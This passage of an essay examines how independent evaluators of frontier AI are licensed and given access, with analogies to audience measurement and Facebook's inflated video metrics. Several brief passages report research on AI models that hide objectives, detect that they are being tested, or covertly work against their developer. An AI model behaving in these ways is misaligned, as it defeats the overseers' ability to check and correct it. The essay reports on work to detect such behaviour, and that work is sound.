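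Applicants propose their own benchmarks and methods, and the agency must consider whether they have enough technical expertise and manage conflicts of interest. An IVO may charge a developer the market rate, provided the fee doesn't depend on the result. It must also have no "operational or management dependence" on the company it assesses, and the agency will have to decide what this phrase covers. METR used free credits from OpenAI to investigate the company's agents, which looks at least a little like operational dependence. Adan and colleagues count such credits as only partial control for the evaluator, because the provider can withdraw them. In the twelve African evaluation projects they studied, people who designed the tests but didn't control the computing or model access were at most partly independent. A strict reading of California's phrase might therefore exclude some of the most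 experienced evaluators.

AB 1405 requires AI auditors to register, which is easier than getting designated. From 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. An audit is covered if it assesses the controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law, so a test of whether a model can write malware often wouldn't be covered. To register, an auditor must pay a fee and file a description of its services, certifications and operating procedure, including the basis for any claim that its methods are accurate. The agency publishes this information, but the law doesn't require it to examine the auditor's competence first.

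Registered auditors must follow the rules of conduct set out in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). They can't audit their own work or a company in which they have a compromising interest, and the team must collectively have the skills for the job. Nobody may work on an audit if, in the previous 12 months, they were employed by the developer and had material responsibility for the subject of the audit. An earlier draft would also have stopped auditors from joining the developer for a year after the audit. The final law stops individuals from seeking or accepting a job with the developer only while they are working on the audit.

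Licensed accountants satisfy most of these rules by following their own profession's standards. This avoids regulating the same firm twice, but an accounting licence is weak evidence that somebody can assess a frontier model.

Illinois lets AI developers decide who is qualified to audit them. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations. Their auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the findings. No official checks beforehand that the auditor meets these requirements. But the audit report must name the people involved and disclose their conflicts, and the law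 allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for repeats, according to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026).

The audit is also narrow. The auditor checks only whether the developer has complied with the law's section on safety frameworks, which are developers' written procedures for managing catastrophic risks. The developer writes the framework and chooses the thresholds at which it would treat a model as dangerous. An auditor could therefore give a clean report to a developer with lax thresholds, as long as the developer kept to them.

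The Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026) lets evaluators propose their own risk thresholds. An applicant lists the harms it wants to prevent, defines an acceptable level of each risk and says how it will measure success. The department can reject a weak proposal, but if it approves evaluators with different definitions, developers will be able to choose the evaluator whose definition suits them.

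The commissioner can revoke approval if an evaluator stops being independent, misleads people or fails to follow its own measures. More unusually, the commissioner can also revoke it if a verified model causes the kind of harm the evaluator claimed to guard against, and this reflects a serious weakness in the evaluator's methods. This is a good rule because it holds evaluators accountable for their record, as bond defaults do for rating agencies. But it will have little force against rare disasters in a trial that lasts three and a half years. The department must evaluate the trial by the end of 2028, only 15 months after it starts, when it may have few results to assess.

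Other states are further behind. Virginia has ordered a study of whether IVOs would work. A bill introduced in Ohio would let the attorney general license evaluators and revoke their licences when their methods become obsolete, which is sensible because AI tests become outdated so quickly.

### Washington and Brussels

Two federal proposals would license evaluators and require developers to use them. The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that two members of the House of Representatives released in June 2026, would have CAISI, the federal government's evaluation institute, license IVOs to audit frontier models twice a year. It would also override some state AI laws. The FRONTIER AI Act, introduced in July, would have the Commerce Department license evaluators and require an assessment every six months. According to Kalkar and colleagues, the first was still a draft in October 2026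 and the second had not been enacted.

The European Union doesn't license companies to evaluate general-purpose models. Under its AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint people to do it. Since August 2026 it has been able to use this power when a developer's documents are not enough to judge whether the developer is complying, or to investigate a risk that could affect Europe as a whole. It can demand access to the model and to source code.

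The experts the European Commission appoints must have relevant expertise and be independent of every AI provider. This is stricter than California's test, which requires independence only from the company being assessed. An evaluator that depended on one developer for funding could assess a rival in California, but would probably not qualify in Europe. The Commission can also draw on a scientific panel whose members can formally alert it to a risk, and Stan reports that Europe appointed 60 independent experts in June 2026.

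Developers that sign a voluntary 2025 code of practice agree to have qualified outside evaluators test their riskiest models. They can skip this if the model is as safe as one already assessed, or if they look for a qualified evaluator and can't find one. The second exception could matter a good deal while evaluators are scarce, and the developer is the first to judge who is qualified.

### What a licence can certify

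A licensing body might check whether a developer is well run, whether a laboratory does its tests properly, or whether those tests support the conclusions people draw from them. International standards help a great deal with the first two checks and much less with the third.

An auditor can check a developer's management against ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems. The auditor asks who is responsible for each risk, whether staff follow written procedures, and what the company did about past failures. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets requirements for the bodies that audit and certify developers. A certified developer could still release a dangerous model, because the certificate covers the company's procedures. The Illinois audit is similar to an ISO/IEC 42001 audit.

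Under ISO/IEC 17025, the standard for testing laboratories, an accreditor checks that staff are competent, equipment is suitable and records allow someone else to trace a result. An AI evaluator could meet much of this standard today. It would need to record the exact model version, prompts, tools and computing budget, and to repeat its tests, since a model can answer the same question differently each time.

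Laboratories also take proficiency tests, in which an organiser sends them samples whose contents it already knows. Kalkar and colleagues want similar tests for AI evaluators, preferably hidden among ordinary jobs so that the evaluators don't make a special effort.

A competent laboratory can still use an invalid method. If two laboratories give a model the same 500 questions about virology and both report a score of 82%, their agreement suggests that both did the work properly. But a regulator still couldn't tell from that score whether the model could help an amateur make a dangerous virus. ISO/IEC 17025 requires laboratories to validate methods they have invented, but someone still has to find the evidence to do so.

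In 2016, a council of scientists advising President Obama concluded that bite-mark analysis, which trained forensic examiners had presented in court for decades, lacked scientific support. Stricter licensing of the examiners would not have helped, because the problem was the method they all used.

Kalkar and colleagues point to drug testing and nuclear power as fields where regulators ask for proof that a method works. A drug laboratory can add a known amount of a substance to a sample and check whether its test measures that amount correctly. Engineers can compare a computer model of a reactor with experimental results. AI evaluators rarely have a known answer to check against, so a test that finds no dangerous ability may only mean that the evaluator didn't prompt the model well enough or that the model detected that it was being tested.

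Even simple counting tells an evaluator less than one might hope. If a model gives no dangerous answers to n randomly chosen prompts, the upper 95% confidence limit on its rate of dangerous answers is roughly

3 ÷ n

Even if a model gives no dangerous answers to 3,000 test prompts, its true rate of dangerous answers could still be as high as one in 1,000. At that rate, ten million similar requests would produce 10,000 dangerous answers. This estimate assumes that the test prompts are a random sample of what people will ask. Nielsen can try to sample households at random, but nobody has a list of future prompts to sample from, and an attacker will keep rephrasing a request until something works.

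A promising way to get test cases with known answers is to plant flaws in models deliberately. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to work out what it was. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data succeeded, but the fourth, which could only send the model questions, did not. Exercises like this can show which methods find a planted flaw and how much access they need. They reveal less about flaws that arise by accident, which may be harder to find.

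For now, Kalkar and colleagues would separate what evaluators can already verify from what still lacks a reliable method. Research institutes would test the methods, and evaluators would have to admit when no validated method exists. An early licence would therefore provide the least coverage for some of legislators' main concerns.

### From application to revocation

Kalkar and colleagues propose a fuller licensing system than any state has enacted. To see how it would work, imagine a 12-person firm called Tarn that tests whether AI models can break into computer networks.

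Tarn applies to a designation and oversight body, which decides who may work as an IVO and never carries out evaluations itself. The body might be a government agency or a non-profit, like the organisation that accredits American engineering degrees. Kalkar and colleagues see some advantage in shielding it from political swings and government pay limits. The body checks Tarn's technical knowledge, record-keeping, security and conflicts of interest. Because Tarn is small, it can submit detailed protocols and signed declarations instead of setting up a compliance department. Its staff would also need professional certificates, which don't exist yet.

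The body designates Tarn for cybersecurity work only. If a job also requires knowledge of power grids, Tarn can bring in a specialist, but one lead organisation must remain accountable for the whole assessment.

The administrator of the pooled fund assigns Tarn to a new model for its first assessment. Tarn's bid names the version it will test, the question it wants to answer and the evidence it needs. Tarn must record and justify any later changes to this plan. The oversight body checks that Tarn isn't asking for more access than the question requires. When the developer refuses to hand over some logs and offers a summary instead, an arbitration authority decides whether the summary is enough, and both sides must accept its decision.

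Tarn finds that the model can break into three of 20 simulated company networks without human help. It reports this result separately from anything it found through unplanned exploration. The developer adds a safeguard, and Tarn tests the model again, partly to check that the safeguard hasn't caused a new problem. If the developer still disputes the finding, a panel of other designated evaluators gives a second opinion, and any remaining disagreement stays on the record. A regulator, court or insurer can use the finding as evidence for its own decision, but Tarn doesn't decide whether the developer may release the model.

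The oversight body later reviews some of Tarn's assessments, choosing them at random, after complaints or because the stakes are high. If it chose only at random and reviewed one assessment in five, and Tarn did four a year, Tarn would have a 41% chance of no review in its first year and a 17% chance of none in its first two. Reviews of high-stakes work would catch problems sooner, and most evaluations of frontier models are probably high-stakes.

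Suppose the reviewers find that on a later job Tarn stopped every attempted break-in after an hour, although the model was still making progress, and then reported that the model couldn't break in. They would call this work materially deficient, and Tarn would have to repeat the tests at its own expense. For a smaller fault, such as an incomplete record, it would get a deadline for a correction. If Tarn made the same kind of mistake again, the body would stop giving it new assignments, review its designation and, if the work was still below standard, revoke it.

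Losing this designation would hurt Tarn far more than losing accreditation hurt Nielsen, because the fund gives work only to designated evaluators. But if there were only two or three good cybersecurity teams, the oversight body would be reluctant to lose one, just as networks were reluctant to give up Nielsen's ratings. A licensing law should also settle in advance whether to retest the models that Tarn had already cleared.

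### The case against licensing now

The Business Software Alliance, a trade body for software companies, objected to an earlier version of AB 1405 because the auditing industry was still developing and audits would be costly, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The first objection is strong. A licence can make an evaluator seem able to answer questions that nobody can yet answer reliably, and rules based on today's methods may stay in force after those methods are no longer used.

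Waiting also has a downside, because developers are already hiring evaluators on their own terms. A licensing body can check expertise, records, security and conflicts of interest now, and add requirements about methods as the evidence improves. This staged approach is reasonable if each licence and report states clearly what it leaves out. AB 1405 partly meets this condition by requiring auditors to list anything within the audit's scope that they didn't assess, and any important gaps in their access. California must also publish a statement that its criteria are not an endorsement of any AI system, though customers may not read it.

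Business groups, including the alliance, also want one national set of AI rules. As more states pass laws, an evaluator might have to apply separately in each state, and a developer might have to pay for much the same assessment several times. So far there is little duplication, because only Illinois requires an audit. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the rest of the Illinois law largely follows California's and New York's.

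The states may also recognise one another's work. California's agency must, where practicable, accept reports prepared for similar requirements elsewhere. Connecticut must consider reciprocity with other states when it evaluates its trial. Illinois will let developers follow an equivalent federal law instead of its own if that law also requires independent audits. A single federal system would be simpler, but it would let one politically controlled agency decide who may evaluate AI, and CAISI already has instructions to defend American companies against foreign regulation.

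The shortage of evaluators is harder to solve. Kalkar and colleagues add that the existing pool overlaps heavily with the developers' own staff and contractors. They cite researchers at the Center for Democracy & Technology, who warn that evaluators and developers often share friends, professional networks and ideas about which risks matter. Even evaluators with no financial conflict could therefore all overlook the same risks.

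Employment rules can reduce this closeness, but they also leave fewer qualified evaluators, because people who have built frontier models are often the best qualified to test them. California's 12-month rule is a fair compromise, since it keeps people away from their own recent work without banning them from the field. Recruiting from other professions would help more in the long run. A team that tests an AI tutor, for example, needs someone who understands teaching. Newcomers will also need computing power and access to models. Kenya's AI Safety Institute wrote tasks and translated data for an international testing exercise in 2025, but Adan and colleagues found no record that it ran any of the models.

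The last objection is that a weak certificate could protect a developer from the people its model harms. SB 813 would have done this in its early form. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025) described an early version as giving civil immunity for harm caused by a model that a state-designated private body had certified. In the early text preserved in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the protection was a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which an injured person would have had to disprove. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) names Fathom, a non-profit that promotes IVOs, as the bill's source.

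The argument for such protection is that developers need a reason to volunteer. It would create demand for certificates, but developers would have good reason to prefer a careless evaluator, because they would get the same protection as from a thorough one. California dropped the presumption, and courts there may treat an audit as relevant but not conclusive.

Connecticut allows a developer to use its verification as evidence only when a private party sues over injury or property damage, and only for risks that the evaluator had state approval to assess. The developer can't use it at all if it acted recklessly, misled the evaluator or failed to make a required correction. The attorney general can bring a case regardless of the verification. These limits seem about right, although a jury may still give a state-approved evaluator more credit than its methods deserve.

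The Great American AI Act would also protect evaluators, by making them immune from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct. Without some protection, a small non-profit might not dare to assess a frontier model, since a single lawsuit could bankrupt it. But immunity also reduces what an evaluator stands to lose by being lenient or careless. If Congress grants immunity, it will need another way to hold evaluators accountable, such as the quality reviews that caught Tarn.

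## Who controls the data and the right to publish

Real evaluators have nobody to appeal to when a developer refuses to hand over its logs, whereas the imaginary evaluator Tarn could go to an arbitrator. The company decides what evaluators see and when, and their contract limits what they can publish. A company can therefore influence a finding without changing any scores. It can withhold a dataset, delay access until a week before launch, keep its engineers out of interviews, or remove paragraphs from the final report.

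### Facebook's missing viewers

Online platforms often measure their own audiences and give advertisers figures from their own servers. In September 2016 Facebook admitted that for about two years it had overstated the average time people spent watching videos on its site. It had defined the average as total viewing time divided by the number of people who played the video, but it had divided by only the number who watched for at least three seconds.

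Suppose ten people play a video. Four leave after one second and six watch for 20 seconds, which makes 124 seconds in all. The true average is 12.4 seconds, but Facebook would have divided by six and reported 20.7, which is 67% too high. In general,

reported average ÷ true average = everyone who played ÷ those who watched at least three seconds

Facebook told Publicis, a group that buys advertising, that the average was probably 60–80% too high. By this formula, roughly 38–44% of people had left within three seconds. Advertisers who sued the company later alleged that the average was 150–900% too high, which would mean that 60–90% had left.

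Facebook said the mistake hadn't affected anyone's bill, because it charged for ads based on other measures. But an advertiser deciding how to split a budget between Facebook and television would have looked at viewing time. The advertisers also alleged that Facebook had known about the problem since early 2015. Facebook denied this and settled in 2019 for $40 million, about five hours of its revenue that year, without admitting wrongdoing.

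Advertisers could have found the error by dividing the total viewing time by the number of plays, but Facebook had given them the average instead of those two figures.

### Article 24

Article 24 of the European Media Freedom Act, which has applied in the European Union since August 2025, regulates companies that measure their own audiences. Every audience measurer must use transparent, impartial and verifiable methods. Those with proprietary systems, such as the large platforms, must also explain their methods in detail to media companies and advertisers, free of charge. An independent auditor must check the method and how the company applies it every year. A media company can also ask for the results for its own programmes or articles, including unaggregated data.

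The audit is the most useful of these duties. Facebook's published definition was correct, so a rule that only required it to explain its method might not have exposed the mistake. An auditor who recalculated a few averages would have found it. Article 24 is weaker than it could be because it protects trade secrets and leaves the choice of auditor to the platform. Even so, it gives broadcasters and advertisers more than businesses that buy AI models have, since those businesses have no similar right to the developer's raw test results.

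### The promises of September 2026

AI developers have let outsiders test unfinished models for some years. OpenAI says it began doing so with GPT-4, and for GPT-5 it arranged outside tests of deception, laboratory planning, hacking and the ability to work alone for long periods. This kind of testing reveals little about how a company trains its models or what the models do inside the company.

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that every leading developer give "ongoing, employee-like access" to a team of outside evaluators. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine training as well as finished models. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for the others. Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI on 12 September, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

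Amodei compared the arrangement to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks, but a bank can't dismiss its supervisor. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it gives the non-profit METR. Anthropic also still chooses which outsiders to admit. The same month, it declined to submit its latest model to a leading British safety institute for testing, as Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*.

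The Trump administration then secured a broader but vaguer promise. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed an accord on internal controls and independent audits (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The accord had no deadlines until December, when the six companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month. They will also aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by the end of January. The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*).

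A company could probably keep this promise by hiring a firm to read its procedures. Employee-like access is a much bigger commitment, so it matters which one a developer claims to fulfill.

### What the evaluators asked for

On 18 September more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations, among them the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They set five conditions:

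- Evaluators keep full editorial control, disclose their conflicts, and have no other significant business with the developer.
- Each developer takes in several organisations with different expertise and lets them say where they disagree.
- Evaluators can publish their methods, findings and terms of access, and can speak directly to the board.
- Developers can't punish evaluators for an unflattering result, and the evaluators' funding survives one.
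- Evaluators get the access that senior employees have when they do comparable risk assessments, including private conversations with staff.

Some of the signatories work for evaluators such as METR and Transluce, so they were partly arguing for their own field's interests. Most of the conditions would still help readers at least as much as evaluators.

Anthropic announced its partnership with Accenture the same day in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Accenture would probably fail the Forum's first condition because it does other business with Anthropic. Anthropic acknowledged that there were no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

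The Forum's conditions let developers redact reports to protect critical interests in intellectual property, security, privacy, public safety and customers' information. The redaction process must have a time limit, but this seems to cover only how long a company can take to decide what to redact, so a redacted passage could stay hidden permanently. A developer that could show its critical interests were at stake could remove most of the evidence from a report and still meet the conditions.

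### The terms they got

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that the company had started to give a METR team employee-like access and that METR would publish its risk assessments. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions. Their access to tools and systems is almost the same as that of Anthropic's own risk team, according to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026). As described, this arrangement comes close to the Forum's fifth condition, though *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) notes that Anthropic can still require some redactions.

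OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce on 16 November. It offered them "some of the same internal resources" that its researchers use, depending on what each evaluation needs. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord and didn't mention Altman's pledge. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but concludes that the agreements don't fulfil the pledge. That conclusion seems right, since employees don't normally negotiate a separate list of files for each question they want to answer.

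METR's assessment of Anthropic and Apollo's pilot at OpenAI have the most detailed published terms.

| Term | AI Evaluator Forum's conditions | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | AI systems, serious incidents and company practices | How much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research | Whether models could covertly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would detect it |
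| Duration | No minimum | 12 August to 29 October 2026 | Four months |
| Payment | None that depends on the findings | No fee, but free use of Anthropic's models | Apollo's general policy is to charge a market price |
| Redaction | Only to protect listed interests, within a time limit | Anthropic could remove any non-public information | OpenAI may request removal of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
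| Staff interviews | Candid, one-to-one | About fifteen | Apollo needs OpenAI's formal confirmation, or its own independent proof, to publish what it learns |
| Reporting that something was withheld | Evaluators can disclose their access and terms | METR could disclose redactions and whether its findings depended on them | Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions and report a refused confirmation |

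Apollo has six people on the pilot. They will examine four claims: that training gave models no incentive to subvert their developer, that models don't try to when given tough tests, that they haven't tried during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal an attempt. Apollo will publish two reports, each listing the questions it could not assess.

The other OpenAI agreements serve different purposes. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will look for problems during training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work, which seems fair, since the project is useful but not primarily an outside check.

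METR plans to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which models learn from rewards. It can set its own priorities, but only within that run and the agreed access. The largest run is a sensible place to start, although METR will learn less about problems that appear elsewhere. METR and OpenAI have also provisionally agreed on another test of OpenAI's monitoring. Transluce is the fourth evaluator in this first phase, which focuses on alignment and safeguards during training and internal use.

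### What METR found and could not show

METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November, is so far the best test of what deep access can produce. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a factor near 1.3 or 3. It also guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%.

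Readers can see some of the reasoning behind METR's estimate, so those who prefer a lower figure can explain why. On Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks, scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) recounts METR's two possible explanations, that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than others.

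METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses at the top that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most informative, and that much of the removed evidence had more than one plausible interpretation. That ambiguity matters more than the amount of text removed, because readers have to trust METR's judgement on a question that divides researchers at both METR and Anthropic, whereas if the evidence clearly pointed one way, they would only have to trust METR to describe it honestly.

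The promise that Anthropic would have no veto was accurate but limited. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's post. Almost everything an embedded evaluator learns is non-public, so a company with this right can make a conclusion hard to check by removing the supporting details, without suppressing the conclusion itself.

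Earlier redactions mattered less. METR's Lucas Sato listed what METR's 2025 report on GPT-5 left out: details of an assurance checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report to OpenAI. None of these omissions affected the conclusions. That evaluation examined a model, whereas the 2026 assessment needed internal figures on computing, staff and AI use. Deeper access may let evaluators answer more important questions, but the evidence will often be harder to publish.

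Access also helped readers in ways that a public report could not. Anthropic's public risk report in August described AI's boost to its research as significant but short of a doubling. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was slightly below a factor of two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement was technically defensible, but a reader would have come away with a lower number and more confidence than Anthropic had.

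METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. Anthropic could have kept this assessment from the public if it had controlled whether METR published it.

In an earlier review, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a negative one. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, partly because of evidence that had appeared since, but judged Anthropic's own evidence inadequate. Anthropic planned to revise its report, and METR published separate reviews of the original and the expected new version. Readers could compare METR's opinion before and after the corrections, which they can't do when a company fixes its mistakes in a private draft.

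### Talking to the staff

Documents rarely show which safety rules people ignore under deadline pressure, or which test everyone privately distrusts. Evaluators learn this by talking to employees. Apollo can talk to OpenAI's staff, but it can't publish what they tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it another way.

OpenAI has some reason for this rule. An employee may be mistaken, know only part of the story or repeat a rumour, and a formal confirmation gives readers firmer evidence. But the company is least likely to confirm a remark that contradicts its official account. The clause would be unacceptable if it didn't also let Apollo disclose that OpenAI refused a confirmation and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. This means OpenAI can't completely hide the gap.

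Employees may still hesitate to talk. On 1 October, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had fired three members of its safety team. The Journal's sources said the three had allegedly given confidential information to an outside AI safety organisation. OpenAI said they had violated its protocols for handling sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*.

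Whether the dismissals were fair depends on what the researchers passed on and why. A company that lets employees decide which secrets to share can't protect its models or its customers. But if the researchers passed on evidence of danger that an evaluator needed and OpenAI would not provide, they would have a much better case, even if they broke the rules. Outsiders can't tell which happened from the accusation alone, because the facts that would settle it are confidential.

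The dismissals came six weeks before OpenAI signed its agreements with the four evaluators. An engineer who remembers the dismissals may wonder what it is safe to say to Apollo, even in an authorised interview. The Forum's conditions would protect evaluators from retaliation but don't mention the employees who talk to them. Agreements should state that staff may answer an evaluator's questions about safety, and that managers may not ask who said what. If only one person could have supplied a piece of information, Apollo might identify that person even by noting that OpenAI refused to confirm it. Apollo may therefore sometimes have to word such notes vaguely.

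### Reasons for secrecy

Anthropic gives two main reasons for keeping safety information private: some of it could help people misuse AI, and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing and training. The first reason is often decisive. Readers don't need the details of a weakness that the developer has not yet fixed, and an evaluator can describe how serious it is without explaining how to exploit it.

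The second reason needs more scrutiny because it also protects the company's profits. Anthropic said its November redactions removed information that could speed up other developers. Withholding that information also serves the public if one believes, as Amodei does, that AI progress is already too fast. But outsiders cannot tell how much of the redacted material would have sped up other developers and how much was merely embarrassing or commercially valuable.

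Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons business committee, asked Anthropic for the full report in November. Pip White, who heads Anthropic's British and Irish business, refused on the company's behalf in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026). White accepted that the redactions make it hard for others to verify METR's work, and called this a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess.

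Byrne (2026) replied by letter the same day. He argued that a reason not to publish something does not justify refusing to share it with a parliamentary committee in confidence, and asked for a private copy by 11 December. He also thought Anthropic's answer added to concerns that AI companies put competition before public safety.

Byrne is right to distinguish publishing from sharing. But a committee of politicians may not be the best group to hold the secrets that rivals most want, and few of its members could judge the technical evidence. A second evaluator, or experts at Britain's AI Security Institute, could read the full report under the same confidentiality rules as METR and then publish a short opinion on whether the hidden evidence supports METR's conclusions. Anthropic already works with the institute, so it would give up much less secrecy this way than by publishing the report.

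METR researcher Cotra (2026), writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies' safety claims are still too vague for anyone to simply verify. She says evaluators should instead investigate open questions as scientists do and let others examine their data. Publishing this evidence could let other developers copy safety methods that work, let outside scientists help set standards, and let people tell a good evaluator from one that is too friendly with its client. She accepts that some redactions are unavoidable.

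The first benefit she describes conflicts directly with Anthropic's reason for redaction, because she wants competitors to learn from the reports. The conflict is smaller for safety information, since a company loses little if a rival learns how to monitor its models better, and everyone else gains. Evidence about the speed of research is much harder to separate from trade secrets, because the figures that prove the acceleration may also reveal how the company achieved it. This made the METR assessment an unusually difficult case, and Anthropic would have a weaker excuse for redacting as much from a report on its safeguards.

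Companies can sometimes release more than they first think. In November OpenAI published several years of data on its models' perplexity, a measure of how well they predict text. Mowshowitz called this an excellent sign. The release shows that a developer can decide some evidence about its progress is worth publishing even though competitors will see it, but it doesn't prove that Anthropic could safely have published its own figures.

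### Clauses that make a gap visible

At a minimum, an evaluator needs permission to disclose that a company removed something. But this permission is of little use alone, because companies also redact for innocent reasons. Suppose two of ten evaluations uncover a serious problem, and the company redacts evidence from both of those reports and from four of the eight clean ones. Six reports then carry a redaction notice, but only two of them conceal a serious problem. A reader who sees the notice should raise their estimate of the chance of a serious problem from one in five to one in three, but cannot tell which of the six reports to worry about.

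METR had better terms at Anthropic. It could also state whether its findings depended significantly on the missing evidence, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they hid, but METR says its descriptions cover every redaction that mattered to its conclusions. Readers can at least see which parts of the argument rest on evidence they can't check.

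A company can limit an evaluation by never providing a dataset, and a redaction notice won't reveal this because nothing was removed from the draft. Under its terms, Apollo will list the questions it couldn't assess, so readers should be able to see at least some of these gaps. Its agreement also rules out redactions made simply because a finding is unfavourable. That is a good rule, but it is hard to enforce when a fact is both embarrassing and confidential. A neutral person could settle such disputes, as the arbitrator did for Tarn.

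An expiry date on redactions would also help, because a figure that could benefit a competitor today may be of little use in 18 months. An agreement could require the company to release each redacted passage after that time unless it gives the evaluator a specific reason to keep it hidden. Neither METR's published terms at Anthropic nor Apollo's at OpenAI include such a requirement.

Evaluators can feel pressure to leave things out of a report to stay on good terms with the company, as METR acknowledged in the Hugging Face investigation, and no clause can reveal what they omit. An evaluator that can lose its access at any time will feel this pressure even if it has a generous right to publish. A fixed term of access, which the company can end early only for a stated reason such as a security breach, would relieve the pressure more than another line in the redaction policy.

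## What happens when the method changes

Every measurer has to change its methods sometimes, because audiences move to new devices and AI models become too capable for old tests. Even a better method causes disputes, because it changes what people earn as soon as the measurer adopts it, while proof that it is more accurate comes much later, if at all. Those who gain and those who lose then disagree about whether the change was overdue or the new method is flawed, and both sides may be sincere.

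### Chance and bias

Two measurements of the same thing will differ a little by chance. If a ratings company samples n people at random and a share p of them watched a programme, the standard error of that share is

√(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

About 95% of such samples give a figure within 1.96 standard errors of the true one. For a 2% rating from 1,000 people, the standard error is 0.44 points and the 95% range is about 1.1% to 2.9%. At the earlier price of roughly $50,300 a point, one spot could be worth from $57,000 to $144,000. The buyer and seller settle on $100,500 because they have agreed to use the 2% estimate.

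If an AI model solves 80% of 500 benchmark tasks, its score has a margin of error of about 3.5 points either way, assuming the tasks are a fair sample of the work that matters. A rival that scored 82% might well score lower than the first model on 500 new tasks. Comparing the two models task by task on the same set usually gives a more precise estimate of the difference between them.

A bigger sample reduces sampling error slowly, since it takes four times as many people to halve it. It doesn't reduce bias, which pushes every sample in the same direction. Suppose 16% of people live in homes with only mobile phones. A radio station reaches 4% of them and 2% of everyone else, so its true rating is 2.32%. If only 6% of a panel comes from mobile-only homes, the panel will report about 2.12% on average, however many people join. With 1,000 members, the margin of error is about 0.9 percentage points,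 so nobody would notice the gap of 0.2. With 100,000, the margin falls to 0.09, but the estimate is still about 0.2 points too low.

Unlike chance errors, which tend to cancel out over a season, biases add up. Nielsen's pandemic undercount was only 1% to 6%, but the Video Advertising Bureau told Fortune that the undercount cost the networks $1.6 billion to $2.3 billion.

Very large data sets can be badly biased too. Hessler's *The Future of the Ratings Panel* describes a Nielsen study of the Fox drama *Empire*, which ranked 16th in Nielsen's panel in December 2018 but 38th in much larger sets of device data. According to Nielsen, 75% of the show's audience was multicultural, and the larger sets did not represent these viewers properly. Nielsen was defending its panel against Comscore at the time, so it had a motive to choose this example, but the statistical point is sound.

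### The portable people meter

In 2007 Arbitron, the radio ratings company that Nielsen later bought, began replacing paper diaries with the portable people meter. Diary keepers wrote down what they listened to for a week, whereas panel members carry the meter for up to two years, and it records any station within earshot whose broadcast contains an identifying code.

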